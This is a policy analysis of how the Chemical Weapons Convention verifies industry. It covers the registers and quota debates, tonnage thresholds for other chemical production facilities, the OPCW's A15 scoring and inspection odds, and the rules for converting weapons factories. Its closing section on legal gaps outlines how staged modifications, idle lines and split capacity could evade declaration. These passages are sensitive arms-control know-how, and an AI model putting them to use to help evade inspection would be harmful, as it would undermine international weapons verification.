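Critics focused on the registers, which would require someone to define the "chemical industry", write rules for compiling them and keep them up to date. If inspectors chose at random, they might visit thousands of plants of little relevance. To take invented numbers, if the registers listed 10,000 plants and inspectors made 200 checks a year, each plant could expect a visit about once in fifty years. Raising the capacity threshold would shorten the wait by removing smaller plants, but some of those might be the most versatile.

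Critics also worried about letting the organisation's staff order inspections. They argued that states would begin to doubt the staff's independence, which could harm the rest of the staff's work. Bernauer cites statements by Brazil and Pakistan on this point. The registers also could not reveal secret plants, because a government that hid a plant from its declarations would leave it off the register too.

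The Western chemical industry, which had opposed the fourth list, seems to have supported additional checks. It asked for fixed points where inspectors could stop if they had found nothing wrong, which would save money and protect secrets. Bernauer also saw a less public motive, which was that the organisation's budget would be limited, so more short checks would probably mean fewer of the long Schedule 2 inspections that worried companies most.

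### The British quota

In 1989 Britain proposed a different way to choose plants. Any state could request an ad hoc inspection of any facility in another state, civil, military or otherwise, and the other state would have to accept. A quota would limit how many inspections a state could request or had to receive in a given period. A request would not imply an accusation, and no observer from the requesting state would accompany the inspectors. Britain modelled the idea on the Stockholm agreement of 1986, in which European states had accepted military confidence-building measures.

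A quota made it unnecessary to define capability. Each government would use its own information to choose which plants to inspect, and the limit on requests would give it reason to choose carefully. Britain argued that this would direct inspections to where concern was greatest and make them cheaper than a random search. The proposal also covered undeclared and military sites, which the German registers did not.

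Critics thought Britain's proposal for ad hoc inspections resembled challenge inspection with some features of routine inspection. One state would still be singling out another state's facility, even if the rules said that a request implied no suspicion. Britain had given few details of how the inspections would run, which made them harder to distinguish from challenges. A British official replied that ad hoc inspections would be shorter and more frequent than challenge inspections, and would have a quota. The objection still has some force, since a state that receives three requests in a row for the same factory will conclude that its neighbours suspect it. A quota also works better for governments with good intelligence services.

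By the end of 1989, the general idea had growing support, including from the United States and the Soviet Union. Bernauer expected negotiators to extend the routine inspection system rather than create a separate one, perhaps by combining the random German checks with British requests.

### Production as evidence of capability

During a trial inspection in 1989, Dutch experts examined the characteristics of plants that might be able to make chemical weapons, and the Dutch delegation gave the Conference a list of these characteristics. They are a better measure of convertibility than tonnage, because a plant's layout and equipment determine how much work it would take to change its product. But an engineer would have to judge each plant against the list, and two governments might judge similar plants differently.

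Trade secrets were also a larger obstacle at these plants than elsewhere. According to the Conference on Disarmament's 1989 report, a group of experts who studied monitoring instruments for Schedule 2 plants concluded that most confidentiality problems arose at multipurpose facilities. An owner who switched between many products would have to show inspectors that a listed chemical was absent whenever the plant was making something else, which meant disclosing more data. Plants dedicated to a single Schedule 2 chemical would have been easier to monitor, but the experts thought there were probably very few of them.

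Some delegations, including Sweden's, thought the fears about secrecy were exaggerated. They believed that states could write the rules to require only what was needed for verification, and that inspectors could settle many disputes on the spot by agreeing on which areas to see. Even so, the owners of the plants that most justified a capability trigger also had the most to lose from it.

Bernauer reports that negotiators expected a capable plant to be difficult to define, so they were beginning to consider actual production as evidence of suitability. A company that makes a difficult product has shown that it has the equipment and staff, and it already has production records. But a new or idle plant has no production to judge by, and making a great deal of something simple is little evidence of what else a plant could make.

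The argument over Schedule 2 thresholds shows the same preference for simple figures. Western states wanted thresholds to reflect a "militarily significant quantity". The United States proposed requiring declarations above one tonne a year and inspections above ten. East Germany replied that nobody had agreed on what was militarily significant, and that several small plants could together make an important amount. It proposed a separate threshold for each precursor, equal to the quantity needed to make one tonne of a Schedule 1 chemical. These thresholds would have matched the danger more closely than a flat figure, but each would have needed its own calculation. The American figures match the thresholds that now apply to Schedule 2B.

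Capability remained part of the rules for plants already under inspection. The committee's list of factors for deciding how often to inspect already included the "capability and convertibility" that inspectors now assess on a first visit to a Schedule 2 site. It also included whether the plant was multipurpose and the gap between its maximum capacity and the capacity in use. Inspectors could assess these factors on site, so negotiators did not have to write them into a trigger.

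### From capable plants to tonnes

In June 1991, when the Conference told the committee to aim for a final agreement by 1992, the committee was still looking for a definition of "capable" facilities. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991), the committee gave this task to Pierre Canonne, a French official who was also handling the technical problems of destroying weapons and weapons factories. Belgium had submitted a paper in May on national registers and the same definition. In June eight states, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Pakistan, submitted a paper on how to verify the chemical industry, and the committee met with industry representatives for three days that month.

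The treaty that the Conference completed in 1992 does not define a capable plant. It uses a tonnage test for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) instead. The register survived as a list of sites, but sites are included based on past production rather than capacity.

The new category answered several of the objections to the German plan. Drafters no longer had to define the chemical industry, because the duty to declare depended on whether a plant made a defined class of chemicals by synthesis. Owners already knew their tonnage, and the declarations revealed little about their products.

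Thousands of sites of little relevance could still qualify, so the treaty limits the inspections instead. Each year, a state need not accept more than three inspections plus 5 per cent of its total declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, up to a maximum of 20 inspections. A state with 200 such sites would receive at most 13, and one with 1,000 at most 20. Routine inspections of OCPF sites were to begin only in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, which gave companies and inspectors time to prepare.

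The rules for choosing sites combine elements of the German and British proposals. The organisation's staff select sites at random, using weights based on geography and what they know about each site. The treaty also allows for proposals from member states, on terms it left them to agree later. This gave governments a possible way to direct inspectors towards plants that worried them, without a free choice of target.

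Tonnage thresholds did not solve the original problem, because a small multipurpose plant can stay below them and a government can hide a factory by leaving it off the list. For those cases the treaty relies on challenge inspections, which supporters of registers and quotas had thought too dramatic for everyday use.

### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators faced a similar choice a few years later over biological weapons. From 1995 to 2001, an Ad Hoc Group of states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The choice was harder here because a fermenter, the vessel in which companies grow microorganisms, can produce a vaccine or a pathogen, and a tiny sample of a pathogen can be grown into a dangerous amount.

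In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a composite text to bridge the remaining disagreements. Some of its triggers depended on a facility's features, such as a laboratory's being built to the highest level of containment. Others depended on the work done, including biological defence programmes, work with listed pathogens and toxins, and vaccine production. Parts of the text combined the two, so that production counted only if the equipment exceeded a certain size.

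The United States rejected the protocol text in July 2001, arguing that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had long resisted routine visits to protect their confidential information. Triggers were a weakness in the plan, because one broad enough to cover every place able to grow a pathogen would have included breweries and university departments, while a narrower one could have missed a small secret laboratory. Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, had wanted declarations and visits mainly to make cheating riskier and harder to hide, a more modest aim than proving that every state complied.

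The group could not continue without the United States. On the last day of the Convention's review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate, and the other states suspended the conference for a year rather than accept. When the conference resumed in November 2002, the states agreed on a programme of annual meetings and did not return to the protocol.

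## Do the present declarations find the chemical plants that matter most?

The declaration rule for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) reliably covers large producers, but tonnage is a poor indicator of whether an owner could convert a plant to make weapons. The OPCW tries to correct for this when choosing which sites to inspect by scoring each declared site on features that suggest versatility. The scores direct inspectors towards more relevant sites, though less strongly than the OPCW expected when it introduced the method. The method cannot select a plant that a state never declared.

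### How often inspectors come

Most of the OPCW's industry inspections now take place at OCPFs. In 2025 it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states, including 130 at OCPFs, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 sites, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in some states might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. India's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urged the OPCW to return to 241 inspections a year, its usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic.

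The Director-General's statement doesn't give the number of sites, so any estimate of the current odds of inspection has to rely on an older count. *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a briefing for diplomats by Gulay and Forman (2015), put the number of OCPF sites open to inspection at 4,278. If the total is still close to that, an average site had a 3 per cent chance of an inspection in 2025, or one visit every 33 years. In 2015 the OPCW budgeted for 169 OCPF inspections, so the chance was 4 per cent. It fell below 1 per cent in 2021, when the pandemic limited the OPCW to 38 OCPF inspections, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022).

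Inspectors are unlikely to catch a conversion in progress. Even if the work took a full year, the chance of a routine visit during that year would be only about 1 in 33.

A site's odds of inspection also differ between states, because the treaty limits any one state to 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), four states each had between 50 and 350 uninspected sites in each of the OPCW's three groups of such sites. A state near the top of that range in all three groups would have about 1,000 uninspected sites, and even if inspectors used its whole quota on them, each site would have a 2 per cent chance of a visit a year. When a large state reaches its limit, the OPCW reallocates the remaining visits to other states.

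### The relevance score

The OPCW has scored OCPF sites for relevance since 2000. The current formula, A15, comes from the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), and it multiplies five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| N: number of plants on the site that make unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | The number itself, raised to the power 1.5 |
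| M: the site's production range | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes a year; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G: product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P: phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals | 7 if at least one plant on the site makes them; otherwise 1 |
| A: earlier inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the years since the last one, divided by 10 |

A site enters the system because of its tonnage, but the production factor in its score is highest in the middle of the range and falls above that. A site that makes 50,000 tonnes a year gets the same value as one that makes 500, presumably because the largest plants tend to be dedicated to a single bulk product.

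The product groups come from a United Nations trade classification. Those with a weight of 7 include pesticides and medicines. The OPCW reset these weights in 2011 to make the scores better match what inspectors had found on site.

For example, a site might have four plants and make 5,000 tonnes of pesticides a year. One of the plants makes a phosphorus compound, and inspectors have never visited. Four to the power 1.5 is 8, so the score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. If inspectors had visited three years earlier, the last factor would be 0.3 and the score about 353. A single-plant site that makes 300,000 tonnes a year of methanol, which is in the lowest-weighted group, scores 1.

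The OPCW regards a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low. A site with only one plant can score at most 147, which requires the top value on every other factor.

All five factors use information the OPCW already has, because member states wanted better targeting without having to declare more. The formula therefore has to estimate versatility from indirect signs. For example, it counts plants without distinguishing dedicated from multipurpose ones, so four dedicated plants contribute a factor of 8, while one multipurpose plant able to make forty products contributes 1. Because the factors are multiplied, a single mistake can also change the score a great deal. If the pesticide maker's state mistakenly entered a product code from the lowest-weighted group, the score would drop from 1,176 to 168.

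### From score to inspection

The treaty requires the OPCW to choose OCPF sites at random, so a high score can only raise a site's chance of being chosen. The OPCW divides each state's uninspected sites into thirds by score, with the highest third in Pool A, the middle third in Pool B and the lowest in Pool C. It then combines each pool across all states. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into Pool D.

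For 2015, the OPCW set aside 34 of its 169 OCPF inspections for Pool D. It drew 85 per cent of the other 135 from Pool A, 10 per cent from Pool B and 5 per cent from Pool C. That gave Pool A about 115 inspections, or 68 per cent of the total. If the three pools are equal in size, a site in Pool A is on average 17 times as likely to be inspected as one in Pool C. The OPCW keeps a few inspections for Pool C as a deterrent, so that no owner can rule one out.

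The pools separate the sites by score. The median score of uninspected sites was 47 in Pool A, 9 in Pool B and 1 in Pool C for the 2021 selection, and 55, 9 and 1 for 2022. An uninspected site cannot score less than 1, so at least half of those in Pool C have a single plant and no feature that counts towards relevance in the formula. About 70 per cent of inspections in each year were at Pool A sites.

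In 2021 and 2022, high-relevance sites made up 22 per cent of inspectable sites but were allotted 37 per cent and 40 per cent of planned inspections, respectively. If the 2022 proportions also held for the 130 inspections in 2025, a high-relevance site had about a 5.5 per cent chance of being inspected that year, and any other site about 2.3 per cent. This is a real improvement on choosing at random from all the sites, but in 2011 the OPCW had expected 54 per cent of inspections to go to high-relevance sites.

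The OPCW acknowledged in both reports that the score makes little difference within a pool. In the 2022 selection, sites scoring 100 or more made up 37 per cent of Pool A and 42 per cent of the sites chosen from it. Sites scoring less than 10 made up 14 per cent of the pool but 25 per cent of those chosen, so the least relevant sites were overrepresented. Pool A contains such sites because each state's plants are divided into thirds separately, so a third of a state's plants go into Pool A even if all of them are simple.

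The way the OPCW draws sites from a pool is a likely reason for the weak effect. Each state receives two sets of points:

points for the number of sites = 1 + ½√(number of the state's sites in the pool)

points for relevance = 1 + ½√(sum of those sites' scores)

For each of the two kinds of points, a state's chance is its share of all the points. Its sites split the first chance equally and the second in proportion to their scores. A site's overall chance in each draw is the average of the two results. The treaty also requires an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, so the square roots prevent states with many sites from receiving nearly all of them.

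Suppose a pool has sites from only two states, one with 4 sites and the other with 100, and every site scores 25. Each site in the smaller group has a 5.5 per cent chance of being selected in each draw, while each site in the larger group has a 0.8 per cent chance. If one site in the larger group scored 100 instead, its chance would rise to 2 per cent, which is still little more than a third of the chance of a site scoring 25 in the smaller group.

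The first-visit pools are also running out in most countries. By the 2022 selection, three-quarters of the states with inspectable sites had few or no uninspected sites left. The OPCW expected another 15 states to reach that point within a few years, leaving four or five with many uninspected sites. More inspections will then have to come from Pool D. The OPCW does not divide that pool into thirds, so the step that most favours relevant sites will apply to fewer visits.

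The OPCW adjusted the method in 2019 to make early repeat visits less likely and to reach more states, but it still used the A15 score and the pools for its 2022 inspections. The method is officially temporary, to be used until member states agree on a permanent one. It leaves out the third element the treaty provides for, which is proposals from member states about where to inspect. Those proposals were what remained of the British plan for inspections on request.

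### Plants on the wrong side of the threshold

In 2013 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board began studying verification. Its report, *Verification* (2015), concluded that highly flexible "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) matter more because their owners could more easily convert them to make scheduled chemicals. It gave insecticide and herbicide plants as examples. Plants that make urea or methanol offer little scope for conversion.

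The group suggested that member states exempt some products from declaration: methanol, urea, formaldehyde, the petrol additive MTBE, soap made from fatty acids, and some food and drink. An exempt plant would have to be declared if it began to make anything outside the exemption. The OPCW could then stop collecting declarations on urea production but still learn when a urea producer started making pesticides. But the declaration would come after production had changed, and only if the owner noticed that the exemption no longer applied.

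For products of lesser concern, such as perfumes, starches and glues, the group preferred to keep the declarations. It suggested that the OPCW use other reliable sources to judge whether a visit was worthwhile.

The group was also concerned about plants that the tonnage thresholds miss. A growing number of factories make small amounts of highly active drugs, such as powerful opioids used in anaesthesia and toxins used to treat cancer. Such a factory may be highly relevant to the treaty but fall well below the thresholds, so the OPCW has no declaration to score. The group asked the Board and the member states to review the thresholds but did not propose new figures.

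A recent poisoning shows how small the relevant amounts can be. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died with epibatidine in his body and had been poisoned with it. The Director-General told the Executive Council that epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, and that laboratories have synthesised it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. No reporting rule for factories would pick up a laboratory batch, but a threshold in tonnes is a very weak proxy for danger when substances are this potent.

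### Mixtures and fermentation

States also disagree about which plants the existing rule covers. Some exempt plants whose products contain only a low concentration of a discrete organic chemical, although the treaty sets no minimum concentration for OCPFs. The working group thought the rule should cover these plants. It pointed out that almost every chemical reaction yields a mixture, and that a plant that sells the mixture usually has much the same capabilities as one that sells the pure chemical, apart mainly from a purification step.

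The other disagreement is over the words "produced by synthesis", which some states do not apply to fermentation or other biological processes. In 2012 the Scientific Advisory Board recommended that the term cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. Manufacturers increasingly combine biological and chemical processes, for instance by having a microbe make a compound and then finishing it with conventional chemistry. Another of the Board's groups estimated in 2014 that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020.

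The broad reading would treat two plants alike if they make the same product by different routes. It would also cover many plants of little concern, including breweries, since alcohol is a discrete organic chemical. The working group's proposed exemption for food and drink would remove some of these. A stronger objection is that the equipment in a fermentation plant may be of little use for making a nerve agent, so the broad reading could add many sites with little relevant capability. On the other hand, two Schedule 1 chemicals, ricin and saxitoxin, are toxins that living things produce.

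Until states agree, the number of declared sites partly depends on how each government interprets the rule. Two identical fermentation plants in different countries may have different duties, and only the declared one can appear in a pool. This also distorts comparisons between countries, because a state that interprets the rule broadly will seem to have more chemical industry than a similar neighbour that interprets it narrowly.

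### What inspectors can learn on site

An inspection can reveal much of what the declaration leaves out. Inspectors can see whether a plant's vessels and pipes serve one product or many, and what safety equipment it has. National Authority CWC (2024), India's office for the treaty, says that inspectors check the declared activities and confirm that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice of an OCPF visit.

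The score makes almost no use of this knowledge about individual plants. What inspectors saw across many sites helped to set the product weights in 2011, but a past inspection's date is the only information from it that enters a site's own score. The score drops just as sharply the year after an inspection whether inspectors found an unusually versatile plant or one that could make only urea.

In 2015 the OPCW's computer system made inspection findings hard to reuse. Staff had to retype inspection results into the central database, and the search tools were poor. Inspectors mostly had access only to information about the site they were about to visit, so they could not easily compare it with similar plants elsewhere. The working group recommended making reports searchable and sharing information more widely within the OPCW.

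The group also questioned how much assurance frequent site visits provide. Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct, but the treaty has no procedure for checking whether a state has declared every plant it should. The group therefore proposed that the OPCW search public sources, such as trade data, company websites and patents, for plants that states had overlooked. It also wanted OPCW staff to visit national authorities and examine how they collect data. A state that accepted these audits could receive fewer site inspections in return.

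These measures would work best for catching honest mistakes. A government that wants to hide a plant can also keep it out of trade directories and mislead visiting officials. In Syria, where the former government withheld information about the extent of its weapons programme, OPCW teams have visited 20 locations since March 2025 and believe at least two may be declarable.

### What has changed since 2015

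The Director-General responded to the working group's report in August 2015 with a paper on how to carry out its recommendations, but it is unclear how many took effect. The tonnage thresholds are still in force, and in its 2023 report on site selection the OPCW still defined the A15 score by reference to the 2011 method. In 2025 the OPCW introduced an AI-supported system that scans scientific publications, patents and news, which are among the public sources the working group had in mind. But the system is meant to follow new technology and help the OPCW test equipment, rather than to find undeclared plants.

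The Scientific Advisory Board's more recent work has focused on other subjects. Its working group on artificial intelligence, which the Director-General set up in December 2024, completed its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in early 2026. The topics the Director-General singled out include automated laboratories, the reliability of data and the prediction of molecular properties, but not the rules for declaring plants. The group's main conclusions, presented in the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), were that humans must stay in control and that AI should support experts rather than replace them. These conclusions could matter for declarations if the OPCW began using AI to sort them or to choose sites.

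### The case for tonnage

A tonnage rule still avoids the engineering judgements that troubled the treaty's negotiators, and an inspector can check last year's production against company records. The rule is also the same for every state and implies nothing about anyone's intentions. Governments are more willing to declare that a plant made 250 tonnes of a dye than that it could make weapons.

The working group noted that the present rules bring plants capable of making toxic chemicals under verification, spread inspections across many countries and do little to disrupt production. It also considered the system flexible enough to adapt as technology changes.

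It also makes sense to use tonnage to decide which plants must be declared and capability to decide which to inspect, because judgements about a plant's versatility are rough. A mistake in the A15 score changes a site's chance of a visit by a few percentage points. The same mistake in a declaration trigger could put an honest company in breach of the law, or excuse a plant that the OPCW ought to know about.

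Disagreements between governments about mixtures and fermentation somewhat weaken the claim that tonnage treats all states alike, though clearer definitions could fix that. Even if declarations should rely on objective, checkable facts, that is no reason for OCPF declarations to contain so few of them. The working group mentioned plant type and process type as details that states could add, although it doubted that broad changes were possible in the short term. An owner knows whether a plant is dedicated or multipurpose, an inspector can confirm it in a single visit, and states already report it for every declared Schedule 2 plant.

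## How does the Convention treat a plant that would need engineering work first?

Several rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention in effect exempt a plant that would need significant modification before it could make weapons, although no single clause does so. The main rule is the definition of production capacity, which leaves out any process that a plant neither uses nor plans to use.

These rules exempt plants from declaration, but they don't make the engineering work lawful. Article V, as published by India's national authority (NACWC) in *The Schedule*, forbids any state to "modify any existing facilities for the purpose of chemical weapons production". The ban covers modifications of any size, so a state breaches it as soon as it installs one pump for that purpose. However, an inspector can't tell why a pump was installed just by looking at it.

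### What makes a plant a weapons factory

Article II defines a chemical weapons production facility mainly by its history. It covers any equipment designed, built or used at any time since 1 January 1946 for the final stage of making certain chemicals or for filling weapons, along with any building that houses such equipment. The chemicals are those on Schedule 1, plus any others that could be used as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

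The Convention's definition of a weapons factory does not include the word "capable". A factory that a state built in 1985 to make a nerve agent meets the definition even if it never started up. So does a factory that made mustard gas in 1950 and has made paint ever since. A pesticide factory whose staff could switch to a nerve agent within a month does not, although it may be the only one of the three that could produce an agent this year.

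The treaty treats military equipment similarly. The *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a US government commentary on the treaty, explains that equipment for using chemical munitions counts as a chemical weapon only if that is its sole purpose. A gun that can fire gas shells does not count because it also fires ordinary shells.

The Convention excludes some facilities that would otherwise count as weapons factories, including those that can make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals in question. Negotiators had earlier left this limit in brackets at 1,000 to 2,000 kg, and they settled on the lower end. The limit applies to production capacity, which depends on the process as well as the vessels. A line that can make 900 kg a year would lose the exclusion if a better process raised its capacity by 15 per cent, to 1,035 kg, even with no new vessels.

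A production line with a capacity below one tonne is still illegal if its owner intends to make weapons with it. The exclusion only means the state does not have to declare the line as a weapons factory and destroy it.

Another exclusion applies to plants where one of these chemicals forms as an unavoidable by-product of lawful work. The by-product may not exceed 3 per cent of the total product, and the plant must be open to declaration and inspection under the industry rules. Like the 30 per cent rule for dilute mixtures, this is a modification exemption with no limit on weight. A plant that yields 100 tonnes of the chemical stays outside the definition if its total product is 5,000 tonnes (2 per cent), while a plant that yields 2 tonnes falls inside if its total is 50 tonnes (4 per cent). Inspection partly makes up for the lack of a weight limit, since inspectors can check whether the owner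 has begun to recover the by-product.

The treaty also excludes the single small facility where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, but it limits that facility's equipment. Under Part VI of the verification annex, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. To make much larger batches, the staff would have to install bigger vessels or more of them, which an inspector could see and measure. Because vessel size does not limit the number of batches made in a year, the treaty also caps each state's total stock of Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne. The 180-day notice rule for changes applies to this facility too (OPCW, 2020).

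### Specialised and standard equipment

When a state declares a weapons factory, inspectors have to identify which of its contents make it a weapons factory. The OPCW's *Declarations for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (2008), a handbook for governments, gives the treaty's definitions of specialised and standard equipment and the criteria that inspectors use to tell them apart.

Specialised equipment includes the main production train, which makes, separates and purifies the chemical, and any machine for filling weapons. It also includes other items that were designed or installed for weapons work and differ from normal commercial practice, such as special air filters, containment enclosures, custom control panels and spare parts reserved for specialised equipment. Standard equipment is what the chemical industry generally uses, along with items such as fire-fighting gear and telephones.

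These definitions combine two tests, one based on where equipment sits in the process and the other on its design. A vessel in the main production train is specialised even if the owner ordered it from an ordinary catalogue, while an identical vessel in a dye factory is standard. An air filter elsewhere in the building is specialised only if its design departs from commercial practice. An inspector therefore needs to know what the factory made, or what its builders meant it to make, to classify the vessel, and what other factories buy to classify the filter.

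Member states took until 2000, three years after the treaty came into force, to work out detailed criteria. Inspectors may ask the state for documents that show the commercial standard for an item. A custom control panel counts as specialised if no civilian plant could use it without reconfiguring it. The need for further work therefore counts against the owner, whereas under a modification exemption it would usually count in the owner's favour.

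Commercial practice also changes. Factories that make very potent drugs need strong containment, so as more of them open, features that once distinguished a weapons factory may become ordinary. Fewer items would then fail the commercial test, although the main production train would remain specialised.

### Converting a former weapons factory

A state that destroys a weapons factory must destroy its standard equipment as well as its specialised equipment. Article V allows the state to convert the factory to peaceful use instead "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The state must still destroy the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary industrial ones, but it may keep the rest.

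Once converted, the factory must be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. This is close to a rule about conversion time, but it sets no number of days, and the facilities used for comparison vary widely. A multipurpose pesticide plant might need weeks of work and a urea plant years. If "any other facility" means every such facility, the converted factory must be at least as hard to convert as the urea plant, but if it means a typical one, the standard is much looser.

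Limits on what the converted factory may do make this ambiguity less important. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification Pursuant to Article V*, the part of the annex that covers weapons factories, bars a converted factory from making, processing or consuming any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical. The factory also needs the Executive Council's permission to make highly toxic chemicals, or to do anything else that requires special equipment for handling toxic or corrosive substances. An ordinary company may work with Schedule 2 chemicals as long as its state declares them, but the ban on converted factories removes a lawful reason to reinstall the equipment that would make reconversion quick.

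The annex does compare times directly in one case. Some states temporarily converted weapons factories into plants for destroying chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production at such a plant had to take at least as long as it would at a weapons factory that was closed and under maintenance. Inspectors already knew what a closed factory looked like, so it was a better benchmark than "any other facility".

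A state that wants a permanent conversion must justify it, list the chemicals, buildings and equipment it will use, and explain how it will prevent a "standby" ability to make weapons. Inspectors visit within 90 days, and the Director-General then sends all member states a report with recommendations. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, decides on the request after the Council makes a recommendation. If any state objects, the members consult for up to 90 days. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can approve the request by a two-thirds majority. A single government can therefore delay a conversion but cannot veto it.

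After approval, the state and the OPCW have 90 days to conclude an agreement on the conditions of use and on verification, and work may not begin until they do. The state must also submit detailed plans 180 days before the work starts. If the state and the Council cannot agree on how to verify the conversion, inspectors stay on site and monitor it continuously.

For ten years after the Director-General certifies that a conversion is complete, inspectors may enter the factory at any time, look at all of its equipment and take samples from any area. The state must report on the factory's activities every year. After the ten years, the Council decides what monitoring should continue.

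Fourteen states declared 97 weapons factories in all. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for the United Nations, reports that 13 states destroyed 74 of them and five states converted the other 23. Conversion was an exception meant for compelling need, so nearly one in four is a high share, although each conversion had to pass the same procedure.

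The OPCW (2025) reports that it inspected only two converted factories in 2024, both in Libya. The visits took 25 inspector-days in total, or 12.5 each, compared with an average of about 8 for an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). The original deadline for conversions was April 2003, so a factory certified by then would have reached the end of its ten-year period by 2013.

The total of 97 includes only the factories that states declared, and Syria's former government withheld information about its programme. The OPCW (2026) now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in it. Some of those locations may be weapons factories that were neither destroyed nor converted. OPCW experts are reviewing more than 50,000 pages that the new authorities handed over in January 2026.

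### What a verifier needs to know

To check compliance with a rule that depends on modification, inspectors need a baseline record of the equipment before anyone changed it, notice of changes, and a way to judge how much work is significant. The Convention provides most of this for former weapons factories but very little for ordinary industry.

| Type of plant | Record of equipment | Notice of changes | Access |
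|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons factory awaiting destruction | Flow diagram; inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and its spare parts | Staff may not replace or alter process equipment | Up to four inspections a year, normally at 48 hours' notice |
| Converted weapons factory | Layouts before and after conversion; flow diagram; equipment list | Detailed plans 180 days before conversion; annual reports for ten years | At any time for ten years |
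| OCPF | None; only the site's main activities, approximate number of plants and production range | None | At 120 hours' notice, if the OPCW selects the site |

Inspectors could use the inventory of a weapons factory to confirm each item on their first visit and attach seals or markers. At an OCPF, they can describe the equipment they see, but the declaration contains nothing to compare it with. If they return fifteen years later and find different vessels, they may not be able to tell whether the owner installed them last month or ten years ago.

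The annex requires a state declaring a weapons factory to give the dates of any modifications that "significantly changed the production process characteristics", but it doesn't use significance as a test for exemption. It also doesn't say how large a change must be to count as significant. An engineer might measure it by time, cost, the number of new items or the skills required, and these measures can give different results. Replacing a vessel might be cheap but take nine months if the supplier has a long waiting list. Moving pipes between existing vessels might take a week and make a greater difference to what the plant can produce.

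Ordinary plants give notice of their work with listed chemicals rather than of their equipment. The state must announce an additional run of a Schedule 2 chemical five days ahead, but nobody has to announce new equipment that might later make such a run possible.

### Gaps in the law

An owner could do the work in stages. Suppose a pesticide company replaces some vessels in 2026, improves its ventilation in 2027 and buys new control equipment in 2028. Each purchase has a sound commercial reason, and none requires a declaration. By 2029, a conversion that would have taken two years might take two months. If the company's government intended from the start to make weapons, it broke the ban on modification in 2026, and the plant became a weapons factory once someone designed or built its equipment for that use. If the government decided to make weapons only in 2029, the earlier purchases were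 lawful, even though they shortened the conversion.

Dormant equipment is a smaller problem when its past brings it under the Convention. A production line built for a nerve agent counts as a weapons factory even if it has never run, and states must declare any transfer of specialised equipment since 1946. But the treaty has no comparable rule for ordinary equipment. A company may keep a multipurpose line idle for years, with a store of spare parts, and if it neither makes nor plans to make a declarable chemical there, the line does not appear in any declaration.

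A government might also split the work between sites. Three lines with a capacity of 900 kg a year each would all fall below the one-tonne limit, although together they could make 2.7 tonnes. Or one site could make an ingredient and another carry out the final stage, so that only the second met the definition of a weapons factory. The schedules cover many such ingredients, but some of their thresholds apply plant by plant, so splitting can keep each plant below them. Splitting would not affect the part of the definition that tests whether an unlisted chemical has a permitted use above one tonne a year, because that figure is for the whole country.

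Plans may also be too far in the future to declare. The forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants, due around the start of November, cover only the next calendar year. If an owner decides in November 2026 to begin making a listed chemical in January 2028, the plan need not appear in a forecast until November 2027, when the new equipment may already be in place.

The treaty's bans apply in all these cases. States may not develop or produce chemical weapons in any quantity, and they must declare laboratories and test sites set up primarily to develop them. Article I also forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons". According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, these may include planning, organisation and training, and negotiators added the clause to make it harder to build a secret or "breakout" capability, which would let a state move rapidly from apparent compliance to having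 usable weapons. The clause is of limited help with a chemical plant because it covers preparing to use weapons, not preparing to make them. An army that trains its gunners with gas shells breaches the clause, but a civilian engineer who plans a new production line probably does not, although the bans on development and modification may still apply.

Enforcing these bans against an undeclared plant depends on challenge inspections, which the inspected state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority, which means 31 of its 41 members would have to vote against the request.

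According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, though its inspectors practise them in exercises. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell from the record how many. An inspection of a multipurpose plant could also be inconclusive. Inspectors would have clear evidence of a violation if they found a filling machine or traces of a nerve agent, but versatile equipment and good ventilation would confirm only that the plant could be converted, which is lawful.

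### When an exemption is safe

An exemption for plants that need engineering work first is safe if the authorities would find out about the work and have time to respond before a plant could produce anything.

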